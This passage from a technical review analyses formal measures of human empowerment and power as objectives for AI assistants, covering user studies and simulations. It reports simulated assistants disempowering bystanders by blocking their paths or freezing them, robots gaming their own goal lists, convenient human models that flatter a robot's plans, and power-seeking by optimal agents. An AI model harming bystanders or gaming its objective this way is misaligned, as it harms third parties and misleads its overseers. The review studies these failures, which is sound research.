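The researchers then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each participant worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes without help, then on the same problem for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One was the empowerment-trained Llama model, the other the untrained model with suggestions capped at 20 tokens. After a pilot study, the researchers had raised η to 4, which lets through continuations with a probability as low as 6%, so the trained assistant could suggest much less likely text than it did in the simulations.

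Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy the empowerment-trained assistant more. A majority that large would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time. The assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. They found the two assistants' suggestions about equally relevant, with no significant difference.

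This is good evidence that programmers like an assistant that interrupts less and stops sooner. It is weaker evidence of empowerment, because the published results do not report whether people solved more problems or solved them faster. User approval can even be a misleading sign of empowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. Deleted text is a better sign than a rating because it records work that the assistant caused, but it does not directly measure what the person can achieve.

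### Estimating empowerment from text

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adapts the contrastive method to estimate empowerment directly for agents that read and write ordinary language. Text, unlike a grid, can describe the same state in different ways. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" mean the same thing, but a program that counts states would treat them as two. The estimator therefore first converts each description into a list of numbers, using a language model that gives similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. It then compares futures with and without knowledge of the agent's action.

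They tested the estimator on text versions of a small grid and of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on three rods, where they could compute the true values. The rank correlation between the estimates and the true values was 0.80 to 0.94. When they paraphrased the descriptions, direct counting became much less accurate, but the new estimator's accuracy barely changed. Agents with higher estimated empowerment also tended to earn more reward, in these games and in more realistic web-browsing and tool-use tasks.

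Song and colleagues, however, measure the agent's influence rather than that of a person working with it. An assistant that took over a whole project could score very well while its user had less and less influence on the result. The mathematics would work equally well with the user's messages and edits in place of the agent's actions. An assistant trained on the resulting score would be closer to the original proposal than one that learns to stop at improbable tokens. It would also have the same weakness as effective empowerment, in which someone who knows exactly what they want scores low.

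### How strictly the assistants optimise

The studies differ in how the assistant turns scores into actions, mostly because the teams used different learning algorithms. Salge and Polani assume a robot that always moves to the next state with the highest score. The Lunar Lander copilot also ranks actions by score. In the scheme that Du and colleagues build on, it changes the pilot's input only when that input scores more than a set margin below the best action. Franzmeyer and colleagues' foraging helper took its top-scoring action in evaluation, while the helpers in the game of tag sampled actions from softmax probabilities.

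*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* used entropy-regularised learning, which rewards the robot for keeping its actions somewhat random as well as for a high score. A "greedy" robot in the same paper performed far worse, but it differed in having a discount factor of zero, so the comparison tests the effect of foresight, not randomness. The coding assistants sample their text with the models' default settings, and Song and colleagues train no policy. No team varied how strictly an assistant maximised the same empowerment score, so these experiments cannot settle whether soft optimisation is safer or more useful than hard optimisation.

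### Is such an assistant useful to its one user?

The results suggest that training an assistant to raise a person's empowerment can help that person, provided that empowerment is not the assistant's only aim. The empowerment term had a modest role in the two studies with real people, which had 38 participants in all. The Lunar Lander copilot was rewarded for landing, with a small bonus for keeping options open. The coding assistant imitated finished programs, and the empowerment argument was used only to choose where it should stop. People landed more often when the copilot had the bonus than when it did not. Most programmers preferred the coding assistant to an untrained model with capped suggestions, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of the stopping rule, because the untrained model had not learned from finished programs in the same way.

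When the assistant had a short, correct list of possible goals, inferring the goal got the simulated person there in about half as many steps as empowerment did. Empowerment did better when the list was long or wrong, which is probably usual outside a laboratory. Du and colleagues therefore suggest a hybrid that infers the goal when it can and falls back on empowerment when it can't.

These scores cover only the user, and *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant can raise them while reducing a bystander's control. The cases that harmed the user came from assistants that followed the score too closely or looked too few steps ahead. The copilot that did not land and the helper that blocked the corridor both did what their objective rewarded.

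## Power as the number of goals a person can attain

Channel capacity can favour a board of useless switches because its formula doesn't include goals. Heitzig and Potham add goals by having the robot estimate how likely a person would be to achieve each possible goal if they tried. The robot then combines these estimates into a single number, measured in bits. The idea comes from Amartya Sen's capability approach in welfare economics, which judges people's situations by what they are able to do.

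### The chance of reaching one goal

A goal *g* is a set of states, such as "being in the library" in the hall example. Some goals, such as "never enter the room" and "eat an apple after finishing the coffee", concern a whole course of events, so no single state determines whether the person has succeeded. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that these goals also become sets of states if each state includes the history that led to it. Heitzig and Potham place only one condition on the list of goals, *coverage*, which requires every state to belong to at least one goal.

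The *goal-attainment capability* C(s, g) is the discounted probability that a person in state *s* reaches *g*. The robot computes it by working backwards from the end:

- If *s* belongs to *g*, then C(s, g) = 1.
- If everything ends in *s* and *s* does not belong to *g*, then C(s, g) = 0.
- Otherwise, C(s, g) = γ_h × the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′.

Here γ_h is the person's discount factor, between 0 and 1. The average depends on what the person would do if pursuing *g*, what the robot will do, and what other people will do, averaged over their possible goals. The robot repeats the calculation for every goal on the list, keeping its own policy fixed.

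Suppose someone stands at the library door with a key that works 90% of the time, and each attempt takes one step. With γ_h = 0.99, a person who keeps trying has C = 0.99 × (0.9 + 0.1 × C), so C is about 0.989. For a person who gives up after one failure, C is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. The lock is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the robot's model of the person.

Heitzig and Potham derive most of this formula from six requirements:

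- C depends only on the probabilities of the possible courses of events.
- C is zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal.
- C is 1 when the person has attained the goal and less than 1 before that.
- Before that point, C depends only on how likely each value of C is one step later.
- This dependence is continuous, and better prospects always give a higher C.
- If two situations share a possible next state, with the same probability, that state has no bearing on which situation has the higher C.

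The last requirement is close to the independence axiom behind expected utility theory, and the proof uses the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from that theory. C must therefore have the form F(average of f(C(s′, g))), where f and F are continuous, increasing functions.

The requirements don't determine f and F. Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest pair, in which f changes nothing and F multiplies by γ_h, which they admit is a pragmatic choice. Stricter axioms could single out one pair, but they find some of these axioms hard to defend outside theories of rational choice, and others would need complicated extra notation. One alternative that meets all six requirements is f(x) = x² with F(y) = γ_h√y. A 50% chance of reaching the goal on the next step would then count as 0.71 before discounting instead of 0.50. With the linear choice, C can still be read as a probability.

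### From many goals to one score

*Individual power*, I, combines the capabilities for all goals on the list:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over all possible goals, and the exponent ζ (zeta) sets how strongly the score favours goals that the person can reach reliably. The 2025 paper calls the same quantity ICCEA power, for "informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous" power. It chose the logarithm partly for convenience, whereas the 2026 paper derives the whole formula from requirements:

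| Requirement | Effect on the formula |
|---|---|
| Only the values of C matter, not which goal has which value | All goals count alike |
| I is continuous and rises whenever any C rises; a goal equally attainable in two states does not affect which state scores higher | I depends on a sum with one term, f(C), for each goal |
| Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing | f(0) = 0 |
| Moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises I | f curves upwards |
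| Discounting all goals equally does not change which state scores higher | f(C) is C^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| The scores of two independent situations add up | The outer function is a logarithm |

The form C^ζ follows from the discounting requirement, which is that the ranking of states must stay the same if every C shrinks by the same factor. For positive values of C, only positive powers, negative powers and logarithms guarantee this. Negative powers and logarithms are undefined at C = 0, which is the value for unreachable goals.

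The measure uses a logarithm so that the scores for independent choices add. Someone who can enter any of four rooms and play either of two radio stations has 4 × 2 = 8 combined goals to choose from. The base-2 logarithm of 8 gives a score of 3 bits, 2 for the rooms plus 1 for the radio.

This last step has a gap, because the proof multiplies the separate values of C to get C for a combined goal, which is correct for independent probabilities but not for discounted ones. If the room and the radio each take one step, both have C = γ_h. Doing both at once also takes one step, so the combination has C = γ_h, not γ_h². The scores therefore add exactly only without discounting. This is harmless for one person at one moment, because taking a logarithm never changes which of two states scores higher. It matters more when the robot combines scores across people and over time.

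The examples below ignore discounting and leave out the starting state. Under coverage, the starting state always belongs to some goal, which the person has already attained, so including it would add at least 1 to the sum.

If a person can bring about either of two outcomes for certain, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, which gives 1 bit. Now suppose they choose which of two coins to flip, and each coin decides between two different prizes. They can get any one of the four prizes with probability 0.5. With ζ = 2 the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1, which gives 0 bits. With ζ = 1 the sum would be 4 × 0.5 = 2, the same as for two certain outcomes. The reliability requirement rules out ζ = 1, but any ζ above 1 would satisfy it.

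The exact value of ζ can change what the robot does. Suppose it can provide either two doors that always open or three that each open 70% of the time. With ζ close to 1, the three unreliable doors score higher, at about 2.1 against 2. With ζ = 2, they score only 1.47, so the robot provides the two reliable ones.

Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2, mainly on grounds of symmetry. A person who can enter any of four rooms has 2 bits, and one who always ends up in the same room has 0 bits. If the person ends up in a random room whatever they do, the sum is 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4, which gives −2 bits. They interpret this last case as one in which "nature" has all the power, and they want its score to be the exact negative of the score for full choice, which requires ζ = 2. Symmetry is a weak reason for choosing a number that determines how many options a robot will give up for reliability. The argument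 also depends on negative scores, which their own coverage condition rules out.

### How the score differs from channel capacity

In the earlier example, two buttons each open the wrong door 10% of the time. Someone who knows which button is which gets the door they want with probability 0.9, so I is log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits, at ζ = 1, and log₂ 1.62, or 0.70 bits, at ζ = 2. The channel capacity is only 0.53 bits. Capacity falls steeply with noise because it measures how well an observer could tell from the door which button the person pressed, but the person cares about getting through the right door, which still happens 90% of the time.

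The buttons are a case of the inequality that Heitzig and Potham proved for a single choice by a fully rational person. It holds at ζ = 1 if each outcome is a possible goal, and the proof goes roughly as follows:

1. For each outcome, find the highest probability that any action gives it. Add these up and call the total Z. For the buttons, Z is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8.
2. Divide each of the highest probabilities by Z to get a reference distribution q, which here is 0.5 for each door.
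3. Mutual information is never more than the average of log₂ [p(s | a) / q(s)], whatever q one picks.
4. With this q, the ratio inside the logarithm is never more than Z, so the capacity is at most log₂ Z, which is I.

For larger ζ the guarantee is weaker, and I is at least the largest possible value of I(A; S) − (ζ − 1) H(S | A), which is mutual information minus a penalty for unpredictable results. For the buttons at ζ = 2, this lower bound is just 0.06 bits. The value of I can also fall below the capacity. If the buttons misfire 30% of the time, the capacity is 0.12 bits and I at ζ = 2 is −0.03.

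The inequality also fails for people who make mistakes. At the same 10% misfire rate, a person who presses the wrong button 30% of the time gets the door they want with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. This lowers I at ζ = 1 to 0.40 bits, while the capacity stays at 0.53.

The robot therefore gains by telling someone the code for the keypad, which has 10,000 possible codes. With one try and no code, the person has C = 1 for staying outside and C = 0.0001 for getting in, so their score is practically zero. If they know the code, their score rises to 1 bit.

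The same difference appears when a person's controls are swapped. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider a person with two possible goals and an interface that delivers the intended one 90% of the time and otherwise delivers neither. An observer who sees the result learns, on average, 0.9 bits about which goal the person was pursuing. If somebody secretly rewires the interface so that pursuing either goal produces the other's result, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want, so C falls from 0.9 to 0 for both goals.

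### A model of the person

The 2026 paper takes the robot's predictions of human behaviour as given and offers a particular model only as an example, whereas the 2025 paper built one into the measure. With probability ν the person acts from habit, which includes following social norms. Otherwise they make a *Boltzmann* choice, picking at random but favouring better actions. The probability of each action is proportional to e^(β_h × Q), where Q is the value the person assigns to the action for reaching the goal. At β_h = 0 all actions are equally likely, and at infinite β_h the person always takes the best one.

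In the two-button example, the correct button has Q = 0.9 and the wrong one has Q = 0.1. The person picks the correct button 69% of the time with β_h = 1 and 98% of the time with β_h = 5. If the person also has a habit of pressing the left button a fifth of the time regardless of the goal, then with β_h = 5, C is 0.89 for the left door and 0.73 for the right door. At ζ = 2 the score is then 0.40 bits, compared with 0.70 for someone who never errs.

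The value of β_h may vary from state to state, so a robot with this model has a reason to bring about situations in which people think more clearly.

The strangest assumption in the 2025 model is that the person, when judging an action, expects the robot to respond in the worst way it has not ruled out in advance. Suppose a person has two buttons to make the robot do one of two tasks, but the robot has not committed to what each button means. Either press could then lead to the wrong task, so both buttons look worthless and the modelled person presses one at random. The robot computes C from this random pressing and its own real plans, not the responses the person fears. C rises if the robot commits to a meaning for each button, because the person can then choose the button for the task they want.

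Heitzig and Potham say they made this assumption "not for realism" but to reward such commitments. It also lets the robot work out how people behave before it settles its own policy. As a result, the score is no longer a plain estimate of what people can do. Real people often rely on a helpful machine that has promised nothing, and the model underestimates what they can do in that case. The example in the 2026 paper drops the worst-case assumption. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note about their own results, guarantees based on C hold for the real person only to the extent that the model of the person is accurate.

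Heitzig and Potham show that when states can recur, the equations for a Boltzmann person can have several solutions, even if the model is precisely specified. Someone who expects to choose badly later sees less value in choosing well now, and so chooses badly, while a more optimistic person with the same β_h does better. The 2026 paper avoids this by assuming that no state recurs.

### Turner's POWER and attainable utility

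The theorem that agents tend to seek power also required a definition of power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, begin from the same idea, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, but their goals are reward functions that give every state a number. They write their measure in capitals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)] over random reward functions R

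V*(s) is the discounted total reward the agent would collect from *s* if it acted perfectly. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose someone has to choose one of *k* rooms and stay there, and each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. POWER is then the expected value of the best of *k* random numbers, which is k/(k + 1):

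| Rooms to choose from | POWER | Individual power, I |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2 bits |
| 8 | 0.89 | 3 bits |

POWER levels off because the best of eight random rooms is only a little better than the best of four. The measure I keeps rising by one bit each time the number of rooms doubles, because each room counts as a separate goal the person might have, and no room can substitute for another.

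Turner and colleagues have to choose a distribution of rewards, much as Heitzig and Potham have to choose a list of goals, and the choice can decide the result. For example, if all the reward is in a dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore take any distribution and consider every way of shuffling which state gets which reward. A state whose options include a copy of another state's options has at least as much POWER as that other state under at least half of these shuffles. This supports a claim about what agents tend to do, but it doesn't give a robot the single score it needs to pick its next action.

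POWER also assumes that the agent acts optimally, which Turner and colleagues recognise can give odd results. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. They therefore define a second version that uses the best policy the agent knows about. Their example has five final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one action among an astronomically large number. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that acts blindly has a POWER of 0.50, one that has learned to reach the three easy states has 0.75, and one that knows how to reach all five has 0.83. This version is similar to C, since both measure what a limited agent would achieve.

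*Attainable utility*, from another line of work by Turner, is how much reward an agent could still collect under various reward functions. Researchers have used both this and a simpler measure, which states remain reachable, to make robots cautious by penalising a robot for changing its own abilities relative to a baseline. Heitzig and Potham describe C as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. Like attainable utility, C allows for degrees of success, but it always lies between 0 and 1, so a person with enormous utilities cannot dominate the total. The bigger change is that C measures the person's abilities instead of the robot's. Unlocking the library for someone raises a score based on that person's C, whereas a robot that avoids changing its own abilities has no particular reason to unlock it.

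### Who decides what counts as one goal?

Suppose the robot in the hall has time to unlock either the library or the workshop. If each room counts as one goal, unlocking either gives the person the same power. But if the designer has listed the library's 20 desks as separate goals, unlocking the library gives the person 22 goals, including the kitchen and the study, or 4.5 bits. Unlocking the workshop gives them three, or 1.6 bits. The robot will choose the library because the designer listed its desks separately.

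Because all goals must count alike, a goal that someone splits into 20 counts 20 times. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of goals is open to both honest mistakes and manipulation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot that maximises the score can game the choice of its own list of goals. For example, the robot could raise its score more by splitting the use of a library into many goals than by opening the library.

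Heitzig and Potham hope to draw the list from language models' existing general knowledge of human goals. This would avoid collecting data about any particular person, but the model would still have to determine whether something like a desk counts as a goal.

An appendix to the 2026 paper proposes removing the separate list altogether. Every state in the world model becomes a goal or, where different paths can lead to the same state, every possible continuation of events does. The score then has a convenient formula that looks only one step ahead:

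2^I(s) = 1 + γ_h^ζ × Σ p(s′)^ζ × 2^I(s′)

The sum is over the possible next states, and p(s′) is the probability that the person reaches s′ if they aim for it. The robot no longer has to add up a long list of goals, so the calculation takes much less computation.

This repair brings back the switchboard problem. With seven useless switches and three steps, a person who makes no mistakes can produce 1 + 8 + 64 + 512 = 585 different histories, counting the unfinished ones, which gives 9.2 bits without discounting. The controls that let the person reach any of four real goals give less than 5 bits, so the robot would connect the switches instead. The 2025 paper had already warned that using single states as goals gives poor results when someone refines the world model. For example, if the model recorded where each speck of dust lies, people would be counted as having vast power just because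 they can move dust.

Weighting the goals would keep a person's score from rising when one goal is split into several. If the library has a weight of 1 and the designer divides this among its 20 desks, someone who can reach every desk still scores 1. But goals then no longer count equally, and somebody has to judge how much each one matters. This judgement is at least easier to see in a list of goals than in channel capacity.

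### Should the robot expect people to make mistakes?

Some people who favour human empowerment as an aim for AI reject the modelling of human irrationality. Their example is a child who sees a fence at the top of the stairs only as an obstacle, because the child doesn't understand what it is for. A robot can predict that a fall could kill or disable the child, which would be far more disempowering than a fence. They argue that the robot should therefore use its own, better model of the world to work out what the child will be able to do in the long run, and put the fence up.

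The example is persuasive about the consequences of a fall, which C already takes from the robot's world model, whatever the child believes. But the robot can know that falls are dangerous without knowing whether this child will fall. Suppose there are ten things the child might want upstairs and two downstairs. A child who never slips has 12 attainable goals, or 3.58 bits, and a fence would leave only the ten upstairs, or 3.32 bits. A robot that assumes perfect behaviour therefore leaves the stairs open. If the child instead has a 20% chance of falling before reaching any goal, C is 0.8 for all 12. At ζ = 2 the open stairs then score log₂ (12 × 0.64), or 2.94 bits, which is less than the 3.32 bits with the fence. So the argument for the fence implicitly depends on predicting a mistake.

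The stronger reason to leave human error out is that behaviour alone rarely shows whether someone made a mistake or wanted something else, which also makes goals hard to infer. A robot that attributes too much behaviour to error will underrate what people can do with the options they have. It may then offer fewer options, as it does when it limits the length of a menu. Heitzig and Potham themselves warn that training could produce "convenient" models of human behaviour that make the robot's plans look better than they are.

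A model of people can include ignorance without a full theory of irrationality. The 2025 paper has a version in which people see only part of the world and act on what they have observed. In that version, a perfectly logical person who has never seen the keypad code still has to guess, so the robot still gains by telling them. Similarly, the toddler may not know what stairs do. A robot whose model of people leaves out errors of reasoning can therefore keep many of the benefits, but it still has to estimate what people know. It would also have no reason to double-check a command from someone who knows what each button does but presses the wrong one.

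## Whose power counts: bystanders, inequality, time and chance

Channel capacity and individual power both describe one person at one moment. In most places where an assistant would work, several people share rooms, tools and time. A program that runs a manager's calendar might keep booking the last free meeting room, making it harder for everyone else to arrange their work. This can happen without any intent to hinder them, because the program's score doesn't include the options they lose.

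*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) reported this effect in simulations. The revised version, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, defines the harm exactly and measures how often it occurs.

### When helping one person costs another

The definition compares two assistants in the same surroundings, with the same user and the same bystander. Let J be the bystander's effective empowerment at each step, added up over time with later steps discounted. A trained assistant disempowers the bystander if

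D = J with a reference assistant − J with the trained assistant

is greater than zero. The trained assistant maximises the same sum for the user and gives the bystander no weight.

A theorem gives a condition under which D must be positive. A *local trade-off* is an action that raises the user's future empowerment, compared with the reference assistant, and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Let m be how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant, and let ε be the most empowerment the bystander could regain from everything else. If m × δ is greater than ε, the bystander ends up with less empowerment. For example, four extra trade-offs that each lower the bystander's empowerment by 0.5 bits outweigh gains of 1.5 bits elsewhere.

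This is closer to arithmetic than to a prediction, since losses that exceed all offsetting gains always leave a net loss. The sum can also overstate the damage, because each δ covers everything that follows an action, so two trade-offs in a row may both include the same later loss. The useful point is that harm to a bystander depends on how often the assistant takes opportunities to cause it, not just on how many there are.

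The researchers measured this in Disempower-Grid, a set of 25-cell worlds, each with some walls and boxes and three agents. The user and the bystander each walk the shortest path to a goal cell, earn a point when they arrive and get a new goal elsewhere. The assistant can move boxes. One version of the assistant learns to raise the user's empowerment over the next three steps. The other works towards the user's current goal, which it infers or, according to an appendix, observes directly. The table shows how often each version disempowered the bystander, with 100 random layouts per row.

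| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Pursues user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the objectives could be due to chance in the first two rows, but it is clear in the last two and largest for the assistant that can freeze people. The researchers suggest that the goal-pursuing assistant freezes the bystander so that they can't get in the user's way. The empowerment-maximising assistant already assumes that the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's empowerment, so it gains less from freezing them. More capable assistants did not always do more harm. An empowerment-maximising assistant that can move any box has many ways to help its user, and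 fewer of them happen to obstruct someone else.

The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One that could only push boxes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged the boxes into a narrow passage and waited inside it. A third left a box where it shut the bystander in a corner, because the user never had a goal there.

The third case counts as disempowerment only because the reference assistant moves at random and sometimes shifts that box by accident. Compared with an assistant that does nothing, leaving the box in place would not disempower the bystander. The definition also sets no minimum size for the loss, so rates near 50% are hard to interpret, because an assistant that helped the bystander as often as it hurt them would get the same figure. The program that generates the layouts also starts every user boxed in, which gives the assistant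 an obvious reason to move things. The range of 27–96% therefore comes from worlds designed to bring out the problem, and is little evidence of how common it would be in homes or offices.

The measurements also depart from the definition. Under that definition, a bystander who always takes the one shortest path would have zero effective empowerment from the start. The program instead tries each possible first move for the bystander while everyone else, including the assistant, moves at random. The result reflects where the assistant has left the boxes, but not how the assistant would respond to the bystander's next move.

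An obvious fix is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tests this in 110 layouts where people had to fetch a key before using a goal. The ordinary empowerment assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. When the assistant maximised the sum instead, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the others. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned less. The sum gives both people equal weight, and the paper leaves open whether that is right.

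The question of whose power counts remains even if everyone has their own assistant. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of AI agents, each working for a different user, with a single agent that served all the users. The teams got worse results for the users as a group in every setting, even when the agents could talk to each other. In a test with personal assistants, the single agent fulfilled a targeted request about twice as often. These results are about completed tasks, not power, but they favour an agent that considers several people together. Such an agent needs a rule for weighing one person against another.

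### A total that favours the least powerful

Heitzig and Potham replace the plain sum with a total that gives more weight to people who have less. If I is one person's power in bits, the *aggregate power* of a group at one moment is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I)

where the sum runs over all the people. The number ξ (xi), which must be above zero, sets how strongly the robot avoids inequality. With ξ = 1, each person adds 1 divided by their effective number of options. Someone with two options (1 bit) adds a half, and someone with four (2 bits) adds a quarter. The smaller this sum, the higher P is.

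| Power of two people, in bits | Plain sum of bits | Sum inside the logarithm | P at ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1/2 + 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 and 10 | 10 | 1 + 1/1,024 | −0.001 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 1/4 + 1/4 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 1/2 + 1/8 | 0.68 |

Two people with 1 bit each give P = 0. If one of them loses that bit, that person's term rises to 1. The total inside the logarithm is then above 1 however much the other person gains, so P is negative. The last two rows have the same total number of bits, but the robot would choose the even distribution. When ξ is close to zero, P ranks states for a fixed group almost as the plain sum of bits does.

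The formula follows from requirements much like those for individual power, with people in place of goals, so P depends on a sum with one term per person. Discounting all goals equally must again leave the ranking of states unchanged. Such discounting lowers everyone's I by the same number of bits, so each term must be either linear or exponential in I. Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must also raise P, which leaves only the form −2^(−ξ × I).

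A gain for one person can still make up for a small loss to another. Heitzig and Potham calculate that, at ξ = 1, if two people have 100 options each and one of them loses an option, two extra options for the other are enough to compensate. If the other person already has 200 options, it takes five. These results are all calculations. The 2025 grid experiment had only one person, so it did not test how a robot that uses P would treat a group.

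### Dividing a resource

Suppose a robot has M units of some resource to divide between two people, and m units give a person f(m) bits of power. If each unit gives a person one more yes-or-no choice, then f(m) = m. With four units and ξ = 1, an even split gives each person 2 bits, and P is 1. If one person gets all four units, that person has 4 bits, the other has 0, and P is −0.09.

Heitzig and Potham show that the robot splits the resource equally whenever f is a straight line or flattens out as m grows. They consider a straight line plausible when the resource is money that people spend to get others to make choices in their favour. They also analyse a model in which many people each control one yes-or-no feature of the world and set it by flipping a coin, unless someone pays them a unit to set it a particular way. A goal may specify any number of these features. The curve f then has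 a more complicated shape, but an equal split is still best if the number of units is even.

The result can change when small amounts are of little use. Suppose f(m) = m² and two people share one unit. An equal split gives each person 0.25 bits, and P is −0.75. Giving the whole unit to one person leaves them with 1 bit and the other with 0, and P is −0.58. Giving everything to one person therefore scores highest, even though the objective is meant to be averse to inequality. With f(m) = m² + 0.1 log m, which penalises having almost nothing, the best split gives one person about 14% and the other about 86%.

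The robot's choice depends on the amount of the resource as well as the curve. With f(m) = m² and two units instead of one, an even split gives each person 1 bit and P is 0, compared with −0.09 if one person gets both units. The robot therefore splits the resource evenly again. Raising ξ from 1 to 4 has the same effect when there is only one unit. A robot that divides medicine, land or computing time by this rule could switch between equal shares and giving everything to one person because the supply changed.

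### Power over time and under uncertainty

A robot that looked only at the present value of P could use up what people will need tomorrow. Heitzig and Potham therefore combine the values of P along a whole course of events, using a similar formula:

T = −log₂ Σ γ_r^u × 2^(−η × P)

Here u is the number of steps from now, and P is the aggregate power at that step. η (eta) works across moments as ξ does across people, so a larger η makes the robot more willing to give up good moments to avoid bad ones. With η = 1 and no discounting, a P of 1 at each of two steps gives a T of 0, while a P of 0 followed by a P of 2 gives a T of −0.32.

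The robot's discount factor, γ_r, reduces the weight of later steps. Suppose one plan gives a P of 1 at both of two steps, and a second gives a P of 2 now and 0 at the next step. With η = 1, the robot prefers the second plan only if γ_r is below 0.5. Even with γ_r at 0.99, a step 500 steps away has less than 1% of the weight of the present one, so if a step is a year, later generations count for very little.

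How large η must be depends on what counts as steady. In an example from Heitzig and Potham, either one person has 2 bits while the other has 1 and then they swap, or both have 1 bit first and 2 bits later. They want the robot to choose the swap. At ξ = 1, the swap gives a P of 0.42 at both steps, and the other plan gives 0 and then 1. Without discounting, the robot chooses the swap only if η is above 1. The 2025 paper required this, but the 2026 axioms allow any η above zero, and at η = 0.5 the robot would choose the other plan.

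The last step deals with chance. *Long-term power*, L, combines the values of T over all the courses of events that might follow:

L = −log₂ of the average of 2^(−ρ × T)

A higher ρ (rho) makes the robot more cautious. If a plan leads to a T of either 0 or 2 with equal probability, the robot values it the same as a guaranteed T of 0.68 when ρ = 1, and 0.33 when ρ = 3. When ρ is close to zero, the guaranteed T is close to 1, the average of the two outcomes.

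Only ρ = 1 lets the robot compute L one step at a time. The *shortfall* at a step is 2^(−η × P), which is large when people have little power. With ρ = 1, the robot averages the total shortfall, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the expected total from any state is the shortfall in that state plus γ_r times the expected total from the next state. The robot can therefore work backwards from the final states, storing one number for each state.

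With ρ = 2, it would have to average the square of the total, and one number is no longer enough. Suppose that, after the current step, the robot can have either a certain further shortfall of 0.6 or an even chance of 0.2 or 0.9. If only the further shortfall counts, the average squares are 0.36 and 0.425, so the certain option is better. But if the current step already has a shortfall of 2, the average squares of the totals are 6.76 for the certain option and 6.63 for the gamble, so the gamble is better. The best continuation therefore depends on the earlier shortfall. A robot that scored only what lay ahead would plan to gamble, then switch to the certain option one step later. Heitzig and Potham avoided this problem in 2025 because their equations then had no ρ, and in effect used ρ = 1.

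Because T adds up shortfalls, a longer future contains more of them. With η = 1 and no discounting, a world that ends at the next step with a P of 0 has a total shortfall of 1, while a world that lasts ten steps with a P of 1 at each step has a total of 5. The robot would therefore choose the early end, although people have more power in the longer future. A designer can prevent this by modelling the end as a state that repeats forever, with the people still on the list and still powerless. The papers' examples of permanent states, such as a coma, work this way, but the formula does not require it.

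The order in which the robot combines people and time also matters. Since P treats people as interchangeable, combining people first gives the same score whether one person always gets the whole resource or two people take turns. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that first combines each person's power over their lifetime and then compares people. This favours taking turns if ξ is above 1, but at ξ = 1 the two outcomes still score equally. They keep the people-first order mainly for practical reasons. It provides a single figure for the power of everyone alive at a given time, which learning algorithms can use as a reward and designers could use as a constraint, and it matches common practice in climate economics.

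### How well does the formula protect the weakest?

The priority for the person with less power weakens as the group grows. Heitzig and Potham prove that if everyone starts with 1 bit, no gain to k other people can make up for one person losing their bit, if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. At ξ = 1, this result holds for only one other person. If there are two others and each goes from two options to more than four, P rises despite the loss. With a thousand others, a gain of 0.0015 bits each is enough.

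Protecting one person's last bit against gains to the rest of the world's eight billion people would require a ξ of about 33. At that value, the robot gives almost no weight to anyone except the least powerful person. To raise someone from 1 bit to 1.01 bits, the robot would take half a bit from each of about 19,000 people who have 2 bits. A designer who wants firm protection in a large population has to accept trades of this kind.

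Heitzig and Potham admit that their aversion to inequality might seem extreme. They defend it with the idea of minimal individual rights, which says that each person has some choices that other people's gains cannot override. But P gives no special protection to a person's last bit of power, because the ranking depends only on differences in bits. At ξ = 1, if two people each have 1,000 options and one falls to 500, no gain to the other can make up for the loss. A right to a minimum would instead protect a few basic options however many other people stood to gain, and allow the rest to be traded off against those gains.

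Some philosophers would want a stricter limit. Knutsson holds that making well-off people even better off cannot justify leaving someone else with negative welfare. P allows the corresponding trade in power, because small gains to enough people can outweigh the loss of one person's last choice. However, zero bits of power is not the same as negative welfare, and someone with few options may still be content.

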